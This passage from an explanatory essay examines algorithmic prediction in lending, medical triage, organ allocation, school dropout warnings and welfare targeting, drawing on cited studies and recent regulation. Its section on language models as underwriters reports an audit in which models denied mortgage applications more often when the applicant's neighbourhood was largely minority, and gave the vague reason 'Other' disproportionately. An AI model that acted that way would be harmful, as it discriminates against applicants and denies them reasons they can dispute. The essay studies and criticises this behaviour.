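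A credit score is only a proxy for how well the borrower is doing. Someone who defaults on a loan that paid for urgent surgery may still be glad she borrowed the money.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

American law has usually dealt with unequal lending through disparate impact, the doctrine that a policy can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. *CFPB puts lenders fintechs on notice*, by NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, describes the test that courts have applied. A lender may keep a policy that harms a protected group only if the policy serves a legitimate business purpose and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose.

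For a credit model, the search for such an alternative usually goes like this:

1. The lender trains a model to predict default without using race or sex.
2. It builds many variants by dropping some inputs, changing the training settings, or adding a penalty for gaps between groups.
3. It runs each variant on past applicants and records both the accuracy and the approval rate for each group. Lenders outside the mortgage market generally don't collect applicants' race, so they estimate it from names and addresses.
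4. Among the variants that predict about equally well, it looks for the one with the smallest gaps.

Because many different models can predict default about equally well (model multiplicity), a lender can often find one that is about as accurate as its current model but less discriminatory. For example, the current model might approve 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants, with 4.0 percent of the resulting loans defaulting. A variant might approve 59 and 50 percent, with a default rate of 4.1 percent. Someone still has to decide whether eight more approvals per hundred Black applicants are worth one fewer per hundred white applicants and slightly more defaults. Whether the variant counts as "about as accurate" depends on how much profit a lender is legally expected to give up, so it isn't a purely technical question.

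Under the Biden administration, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, pressed lenders to search for alternatives to their models. LexBlog reports that when lenders had not done so, CFPB examiners looked for alternatives themselves, sometimes using free software.

Industry groups reply that a duty to search is unnecessary. One told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers and to drop policies that prevent this. The argument is good for disparities that cost lenders money, like the one Dobbie and colleagues found. It is much weaker when two models are equally profitable, because the lender then has no financial reason to look for the model with smaller disparities or to prefer it.

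A more serious objection is that the search makes lenders consider race. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's claim that the state's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. Supporters of the search can answer that the chosen model applies one formula to everybody, without using an applicant's race. But the lender chose that formula partly for its effect on racial groups, so this answer won't satisfy people who think race should play no part in such choices.

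### US credit law in late 2026

The federal government has now taken the industry's side on disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) first covered sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the law, recognised disparate impact from 1977 as the "effects test". CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed the test and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July.

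The CFPB mainly argues that ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on when allowing disparate-impact claims under other laws. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB also worries that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider race when they design policies and discourages them from trying new methods. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Many warned that it would increase discrimination, and the CFPB replied that "policy cannot override the law".

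Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that this includes the deliberate use of a proxy for race. Other laws still restrict unintended effects, so a lender's duties now depend on the type of loan and the state:

| Law | Loans covered | Can unintended effects make a policy illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it | All credit | No, but two lawsuits dispute this |
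| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other housing loans | Yes, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 |
| Some state laws, such as New Jersey's | Depends on the state | Yes, but mortgage lenders are suing New Jersey |

The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business loans, according to *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Federal agencies have also stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped in August. But fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

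Fair-housing groups and two analytics and software firms sued over the federal rule in May. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed a second suit on 29 October. Even if a lender's model is as accurate as it was in spring 2026, for many kinds of loan its federal regulator no longer asks whether a fairer model would serve the same purpose.

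### Language models as underwriters

Lenders have also begun to consider language models, which can be influenced by facts that nobody meant them to use. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models real mortgage applications from five states. Each application appeared twice, with the same income, debts and loan. One version described the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other described a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority share but not the applicant's race.

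Three of the four models denied the same applications significantly more often with a minority neighbourhood than with a white one. The gap was largest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7 percent of applications, compared with 34.0 percent of the same applications with a white neighbourhood.

The fourth model, Mistral, denied both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3 percent of the minority versions and 7.7 percent of the white ones. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial, partly because applicants can't fix or dispute a reason as vague as "Other". A finance-specialised version of Llama cited credit history more often in some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained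 no credit history.

Telling the models to be fair didn't reliably help. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama 3.1's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Across the four models, a general instruction to avoid discrimination made the disparity in "Other" more common.

These results may overstate the problem in practice. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't use the prompt format that most of the tested models were trained on. The applications also lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The audit can't show how well any of the models predicts default, because real lenders had turned down all the applicants.

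A lender that deliberately used a neighbourhood's racial make-up as a proxy for race would be breaking the law, even if the make-up did help to predict default. A lender that bought a model without checking whether it used this information might not have intended to discriminate. The Fair Housing Act could still apply if the model were used for mortgages. If it were used for car loans, the CFPB's reading of ECOA would leave an applicant with no federal claim based on the model's effects alone.

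## What has algorithmic triage shown in medicine?

Triage means deciding who gets a test, a bed or an organ first. Doctors and patients mostly want the same thing from a diagnosis, so better predictions should be easier to use well in an emergency room than in a courtroom. That changes when there aren't enough organs or machines for everyone who needs one.

### Which patients to test for a heart attack

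*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) examined 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015 to see whether doctors were testing the right people for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. The tests are expensive, and the most definitive one, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, can cause a stroke or kidney failure. The researchers trained a model on 16,405 facts available when each patient arrived, then applied it to patients who were not in the training data.

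Doctors ordered tests in 2.9 percent of visits, and 14.6 percent of those tests led to treatment. Testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with $46,000 in the fifth with the highest. Overall, 62 percent of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common American limit for good value.

Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. In the riskiest group, only 38 percent had a test. This could have been good judgement, because doctors could see things the model couldn't, such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs to the model for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent. They therefore checked what happened to patients:

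1. They followed untested patients for 30 days. In the riskiest group, 15.6 percent died or had serious heart trouble, far above the 2 percent at which clinical guidelines call for considering a test.
2. Doctors might have seen the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment. In that case they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Yet among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3 percent died or had serious heart trouble.
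3. Some shifts test more patients than others. Arriving on a high-testing shift made no clear difference to patients on average, but among the riskiest it reduced deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

Doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, which means that they were ranking patients badly, and moving the threshold for testing can't fix that. Caution or the fees that hospitals earn from tests might have explained over-testing alone. A better ranking could prevent both deaths and wasted tests, so people who value a year of life very differently could all welcome it. The size of the gain is uncertain because nobody randomly assigned patients to the model's advice. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the tests that high-risk patients missed equal between 16 percent and nearly 100 percent of the number that doctors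 already order.

They also looked at why doctors make these mistakes. The formula that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors weighted the 49 fairly well but neglected many small clues, and they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. The model did better than doctors because it was more complex than their reasoning, whereas Dawes's equal-weight formulas beat experts by being simpler.

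### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Language models can also make both kinds of error. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 clinician-written cases, varying details such as whether a relative played down the symptoms. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in about half of the emergencies, and more urgent care than necessary in nearly two-thirds of the cases that needed no urgent attention. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

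A missed emergency is usually much worse than a needless trip to hospital, so a triage system should have a low threshold for sending people in. Many needless referrals would be justified if the system missed few emergencies, but ChatGPT Health made many errors of both kinds. The test used invented cases, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so current systems may do better.

A model's accuracy when working alone also doesn't show how well patients will choose with its help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave about 1,300 members of the public medical scenarios and asked what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three language models working alone chose the right level of care 56 percent of the time on average. People using the same models were right less than 45 percent of the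 time, no better than people who looked for answers in their usual way.

### A model that predicted spending

In emergency testing, the predicted outcome was close to what doctors cared about. Many American health systems have used a much worse proxy to choose patients for "care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial tool for this purpose. At the hospital studied, patients scoring in the top 3 percent automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed others above the 55th percentile.

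The tool predicted patients' costs for the following year well for both Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of predicted costs, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

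This happened because hospitals spent about $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient. Some Black patients had trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, and some may have trusted doctors less or received worse treatment from them. The tool didn't use race, but it learned from spending records that contained this difference. The better it predicted spending, the more closely it reproduced the difference.

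Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients lost places. They replaced healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, so about 29 of every 100 places would have gone to Black patients instead of white ones.

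That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can know in advance. A more realistic test kept the same data and training method but changed the predicted outcome:

| The model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
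| Chronic illnesses that flare up | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so anyone comparing them only on cost would have chosen the one trained to predict cost. This kind of evaluation was normal in the industry. Obermeyer and colleagues report that when the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading tools, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

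Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent there would have been if the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

The tool's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers on a model that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84 percent. This is encouraging because the improvement required no new patient data. But somebody had to decide how much weight to give cost relative to health. Even a perfect forecast of illness would be a proxy for how much a patient would benefit, since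 extra nursing doesn't necessarily help the sickest patients most.

### Taking race out of the kidney equation

For years, the standard American equation for kidney function also disadvantaged Black patients, though unlike the spending tool, it included race. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rather than measure it directly. The 2009 version of the equation then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because its developers had found that Black participants in their studies had higher creatinine on average than others with the same kidney function.

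This mattered for transplants because patients in the United States can start building up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, even if they aren't on dialysis. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 before the multiplier had an official result of almost 21, and so couldn't start building up time when a white patient with the same blood test, age and sex could.

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the old equation with a new one that omits race. These are the median errors, in the usual units of kidney function:

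| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Old, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Old, with the multiplier removed | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

So the new equation has about the same median error for Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and a larger error for everyone else. On these figures alone, the old equation was better. But an overestimate can delay a referral or a place on the transplant list, while an underestimate can speed them up. Underestimates also do harm, for example by leading a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug or turn away a healthy kidney donor. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, the two professional societies behind the change, also objected to treating race as a biological fact. Race is a social category, and applying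 a single multiplier to everyone in it ignores the differences among them.

More information can make this choice easier. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, gave more accurate estimates without using race and left smaller differences between the groups.

The national transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022, but a new equation alone couldn't restore the waiting time that people had already lost. From January 2023, the network required hospitals to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier and to backdate their waiting time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 people had gained an average of about two years.

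### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

Waiting time counts for much less in the British system for allocating livers. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has used an algorithm to offer many donated livers to named patients. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the scheme could have prioritised the patients most likely to die without a transplant, those who would live longest after one, or those who would gain the most life from it.

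In 2014 a working group chose the third and recommended ranking patients by "transplant benefit". According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The scheme leaves out waiting time for most patients because research showed it didn't help with any of the three goals. But people who favour waiting time often value it as a fair way to take turns, whether or not it saves lives.

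When a liver becomes available, the algorithm uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about each patient to calculate a Transplant Benefit Score:

1. One statistical model estimates how long the patient would live without a transplant. This is the patient's need.
2. A second model estimates how long the patient would live after receiving this particular liver. This is called utility.
3. Both estimates cover only the next five years.
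4. The score is utility minus need, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

For example, suppose a patient's chances of being alive one, two, three, four and five years from now are 60, 40, 25, 15 and 10 percent without the liver. Adding these up gives about 1.5 expected years of life. If the chances with the liver are 92, 90, 88, 86 and 84 percent, the total is 4.4 years, so the gain is 2.9 years. (The real calculation is finer than this yearly count.)

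The score works as a default, because doctors can turn an offer down. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records a median of two named offers per patient, but one patient had 34. The scheme covers only donors who died from brain injury. If a donor's heart stops first, the nearest transplant centre chooses the patient. These livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the period.

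### Why younger patients may lose out

The five-year limit can put an older patient ahead of a younger one who has far more to gain. In this invented example, neither patient would survive beyond five years without a transplant:

| | Age 30 | Age 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years without the liver | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Expected years with it, counting only the next five | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Gain used in the score | 2.6 | 3.1 |
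| Expected years with it, with no limit | 35 | 15 |
| Gain with no limit | 33 | 13.8 |

The older patient in the table ranks higher because the score gives no weight to any year after the fifth, not because any of the predictions is bad. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) says the scheme's designers used five years because they lacked longer-term data. A gap in the data thus determined how much the scheme values later years of life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties, and it wants the scheme to give later years more weight.

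Removing the limit would also have drawbacks. Longer-range forecasts are less reliable, and a 62-year-old in greater immediate danger would often be passed over for someone who could safely wait. Some people would find that as unfair as the present rule.

Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, pointed out that the score rarely gave livers to patients with liver cancer in the scheme's first three years.

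The transplant service defends the scheme mainly by its overall results. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, tested the models on patients whose records had not been used to build them, and compared ranking by benefit with ranking by need or utility alone. In the scheme's first two years of operation, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not get worse. Livers moved from younger to older patients, but this also made death rates more equal across ages. Supporters can reasonably argue that the old system had been failing older patients.

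Longer-term results are less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's ninety-month review. In the years after the scheme began, the figure ranged from 6 to 12 percent. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted part of this period, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the score.

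The service also updated the models' estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, although this had helped the models predict survival. It then commissioned a wider review. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the review's draft report in September 2025, describes proposals to base priority on need, including quality of life, and to stop using age as an unadjusted factor. The draft also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support backed these changes but asked the service to let local doctors keep choosing recipients for the other livers until the new system had proved fair, because some doctors had used that freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantaged.

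In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that implementation of its recommendations would follow.

### Three patients and one ventilator

In 2020, hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators, and officials had to say openly which patients they would save. Suppose three patients need the only one left, and everybody accepts these invented predictions:

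| Patient | Chance of survival without it | Chance with it | Further years of life if they survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 72 | 30% | 90% | 10 |
| Ben, 35 | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| Carla, 60 | 5% | 35% | 15 |

To save the most lives, the hospital should treat Ana. The ventilator raises her chance of survival by 60 percentage points, compared with 40 for Ben and 30 for Carla.

To save the most years of life, a triage algorithm should multiply each patient's gain in survival chance by the years they would live if they survived. Ben gains 0.4 × 40, or 16 expected years, while Ana gains 6 and Carla 4.5, so Ben comes first.

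If the worst-off person should come first, the ventilator goes to Carla, who is almost certain to die without it. That choice saves the fewest expected lives and years, but someone may still think the person in the greatest danger has the strongest claim. Others would say the worst-off person is whoever has lived the fewest years, which puts Ben first again.

Triage guidelines reflected these disagreements. New York's 2015 guidelines were designed to save the most lives and ranked patients by a score of how badly their organs were failing. A University of Pittsburgh framework, which many hospitals adopted, also gave lower priority to people whose other illnesses would shorten their lives. Disability groups objected that such rules could count existing disadvantages against people twice. Pennsylvania revised its guidelines in April 2020 after a complaint to the federal civil rights office.

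An organ failure score can be wrong, and it can seem more accurate than it is if doctors withdraw treatment from patients it rates as likely to die. However accurate the score is, officials can decide in advance how to choose between Ana, Ben and Carla by giving each aim an explicit weight, as the US lung allocation system does. Otherwise, the doctor on duty has to choose, or the hospital can draw lots.

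## Does a better prediction lead to a better outcome?

The ventilator example gave two forecasts for each patient, the chance of survival with the machine and the chance without it. Most risk scores give only one. They estimate how likely a bad outcome is, but not how much an action would change it. The two can differ widely, as with these invented patients:

| Patient | Risk of death without the drug | Risk with the drug | Benefit in percentage points |
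|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Jakob | 40% | 15% | 25 |
| Omar | 10% | 12% | −2 |

If a hospital has one dose of a drug and ranks patients by risk, it will give the dose to Ines, whose disease is too advanced for the drug to help much. Jakob has half her risk but would benefit far more, while Omar would be better off without the drug because of its side effects. More accurate estimates of each patient's risk without the drug wouldn't correct the mistake, because the hospital would still be ranking patients by risk instead of by how much the drug would help them.

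Risk is a good guide to benefit when an action works about equally well for everyone. If a drug cuts each patient's risk by a quarter, the people at highest risk gain most. The bail simulation could also rely on risk, because a jailed defendant can't miss court. But the same risk score is a weaker guide to who should get drug treatment or a court-date reminder, since some high-risk defendants would respond and others wouldn't.

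Economists who favour prediction compare such decisions to carrying an umbrella. An umbrella doesn't affect the weather and everyone knows what it does, so you only need a forecast to decide whether to take one. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reply that they have found no policy problem this simple. For example, higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and a higher interest rate can push a borrower into default.

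### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin began estimating how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 was to graduate from high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores and family income. School counsellors used labels based on these estimates to decide whom to help first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tracks the outcomes of about 215,000 eighth-graders.

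The forecasts were fairly good. About 97 percent of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labeled moderate-risk and under 70 percent of those labeled high-risk. A randomly chosen graduate had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80 percent of the time. However, the scores understated students' chances of graduating, especially for white students. Among groups of students with an 80 percent graduation rate, white students had scores of about 35 percent and non-white students about 60 percent. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped white students before non-white students with the same risk.

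To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students on either side of a cut-off:

1. The system estimated each student's chance of graduating, with a margin of error of about three points either way.
2. If even the top of that range was below 78.5 percent, the student got a high-risk label.
3. A student just below the line and one just above it were nearly identical, but only the first got the label.
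4. A jump in graduation rates at the line would therefore show the effect of the label and whatever help came with it.

The high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12. Five points would be a substantial gain, but the data are also consistent with no gain. The estimate applies only to students near the high-risk cutoff, and help might have done more or less for those at much higher risk.

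Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the money or guidance to act on the warnings. Forecasts may improve outcomes more when they come with support. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

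Wisconsin might also have done as well without individual forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the facts and another only on facts about schools and districts, then looked at the 11 percent of students each rated most at risk. In the first group, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent in the second. If help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group. The argument depends on that assumption, which the study's estimates are too imprecise to test well.

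Choosing whole schools also allows remedies such as smaller classes, which can't be given to one student alone. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". But struggling students in successful schools would get less help, and the state would have to decide how much that matters, whichever model predicts better.

### When an accurate prediction does harm

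If Wisconsin's help had worked perfectly, the students labeled high-risk would have graduated and the forecasts would have looked wrong. A forecast can also look right because acting on it caused the bad result it predicted.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people it helps. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result might be:

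| Alive after six months | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 70 | 40 |
| Hospital follows the model | 70 | 20 |

Twenty more people die, but the model seems to have improved. The chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died rises from about 65 to 75 percent (counting ties as half), because the gap between the groups has widened.

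van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this will happen whenever certain conditions hold. The hospital used to treat everyone, the model divides patients into two groups, treatment helps both, and the hospital now treats only the group with the better outlook. The other group then does worse, while the model ranks patients at least as well as before. Real models usually make finer distinctions, and the proof doesn't cover those.

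Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, since the model would still predict 40 percent survival for a group in which only 20 percent survived. But calibration also fails when a model leads doctors to save people who were predicted to die. van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it hasn't changed the predicted outcome for either group. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, but it can still help patients. In the example, radiotherapy doesn't affect the survival of people with slow-growing tumours, so a model that led the hospital to stop giving it to them would stay calibrated and still spare them the side effects.

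Past treatment can also make a patient look safer than they are. Wang and colleagues describe a model that predicted a low risk of returning to hospital for people with asthma. Their risk was low because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, so a hospital that gave them less care because of the score would put them in danger.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to give randomly chosen doctors access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Developers can also train models to predict the benefit of treatment directly, but this requires large trials or strong assumptions about why some people got treatment in the past. Staff also have to use the predictions for them to improve outcomes. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe an experiment in which employment caseworkers could see which programme would probably help each jobseeker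 most, but largely ignored the advice.

### The poorest, or those who gain most?

As with the ventilator, knowing how much each person would benefit doesn't settle whom to help. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied a randomised trial of a charity's cash grants in rural Kenya, with data on 4,749 eligible households. They used machine learning to predict how much each household would consume without a grant and how much more it would consume with one. They then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most, though some households were in both groups.

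Without a grant, the poorest half of households consumed 45 percent less per person than the half that stood to gain most from one. But the grant's effect on consumption was 64 percent larger among those who stood to gain most. Households headed by middle-aged people were more likely to gain a lot, while those headed by young or old people were more likely to be very poor.

If a grant would raise consumption by $100 in a poor household and $164 in a better-off one, it should go to the poor household only if each dollar counts at least 1.64 times as much there. That ratio is a value weight. In the final 2025 article, Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing households by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". People who would put the worst-off first have no reason to change their minds because of the trial.

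The answer also depends on what counts as a gain. The poorest households gained more on an index of food security, though Haushofer and colleagues think this mainly reflects how the index treats large families.

### When accuracy is worth buying

Even an agency that has decided to help the worst-off may have better uses for its money than a more accurate model. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare improving a model with hiring staff to assess more people. They measure success by the share of the worst-off whom the agency reaches, and calculate a "prediction-access ratio":

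Ratio = extra share reached by assessing more people / extra share reached by predicting better

If the ratio is 2, assessing more people is the better choice unless it costs more than twice as much.

In their simplest model, outcomes and forecasting errors follow bell curves. Suppose an agency wants to find the fifth of jobseekers with the worst prospects, has enough staff to assess a fifth of all jobseekers, and uses a model that explains 25 percent of the variation in outcomes. It will reach about 44 percent of the people it is looking for. Doubling the number of assessments raises this to 69 percent, while improving the model until it explains 45 percent of the variation raises it to only 54 percent. The gain from doubling assessments is about 2.4 times the gain from improving the model.

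Better prediction is most valuable when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything. Many current systems explain around 20 percent of the variation, and in that range small increases in capacity usually help more than small improvements in prediction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. The analysis assumes that assessing someone who doesn't need help does no harm, which is reasonable for a meeting with a job adviser but not for a decision to jail someone.

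Waiting for a more accurate prediction can also delay help until it is too late. Suppose 20 of a city's tenants each have a 50 percent chance of eviction every month, and another 80 have a 5 percent chance. If the city waits three months to see who misses rent payments before deciding whom to help, it will have better information, but 17 or 18 of the 20 will probably have lost their homes. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows mathematically that waiting can also make it harder to rank people correctly by risk. Each person's estimated risk becomes more accurate, but the highest-risk people, who were easiest to identify, drop out first and leave a group that is harder to rank.

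Shirali and colleagues find that acting early is best when people's risks differ greatly or the budget is large. An agency that can help many people doesn't need to rank them as precisely. Their model assumes that each person's risk stays constant until they get help. But a tenant may lose a job in the third month, which gives the agency a reason to hold some money back.

### The case against predictive optimization

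Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They examined eight such systems, including COMPAS, the Allegheny child-welfare tool and the tool that used health spending as a proxy for illness, and raised seven objections. The obvious reply is that human decisions have the same faults, which is true of most of them:

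| Objection | Example | Do human decisions share the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to drop out may simply be moving to another city | Yes, a counsellor may also help the wrong student |
| The predicted outcome isn't what people care about | Courts predict arrests instead of crimes | Often, as with the British loan examiners' short-term target |
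| The data come from a different setting | In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it | Partly, but people can adjust when they hear of a change |
| Lives are hard to predict | A widely used model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did much worse than its maker claimed | Yes, and experts usually predict no better |
| Errors affect some groups more | COMPAS had unequal false-positive rates | Yes, the mathematical conflict also applies to judges |
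| People can't easily challenge the result | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Less so in court, where defendants can argue and appeal |
| People learn to game the measure | Defendants can guess the safe answers to COMPAS's questions about violence | Yes, defendants can also rehearse remorse |

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every system, but for more than half of the combinations of objection and system, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial. They blame this partly on developers' secrecy. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers show otherwise.

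Defenders of algorithms add that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. The health-spending tool is an example. Changing what it predicted removed most of the racial gap in illness among patients with the same score, and nobody can retrain a thousand doctors that way. Wang and colleagues answer that adjusting a model doesn't change the social conditions behind the gap. That is true, but replacing the model with a doctor doesn't change them either. They also argue that people who make decisions themselves keep debating what is fair, while an algorithm applies one definition everywhere. This argument is stronger where such debate takes place, as it may in an admissions committee, but a judge working through a list of bail hearings has little time for it.

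Even a model that is easy to fix stays faulty until someone finds the fault and the owner agrees to correct it. Epic, a health technology company, released its sepsis model in 2017, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company said the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it at least 76 percent of the time, but a 2021 study found that it did so only 63 percent of the time. Liu, Raji and colleagues report that the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it produced alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. A model used in hundreds of hospitals can repeat the same mistake on far more patients than a single doctor treats.

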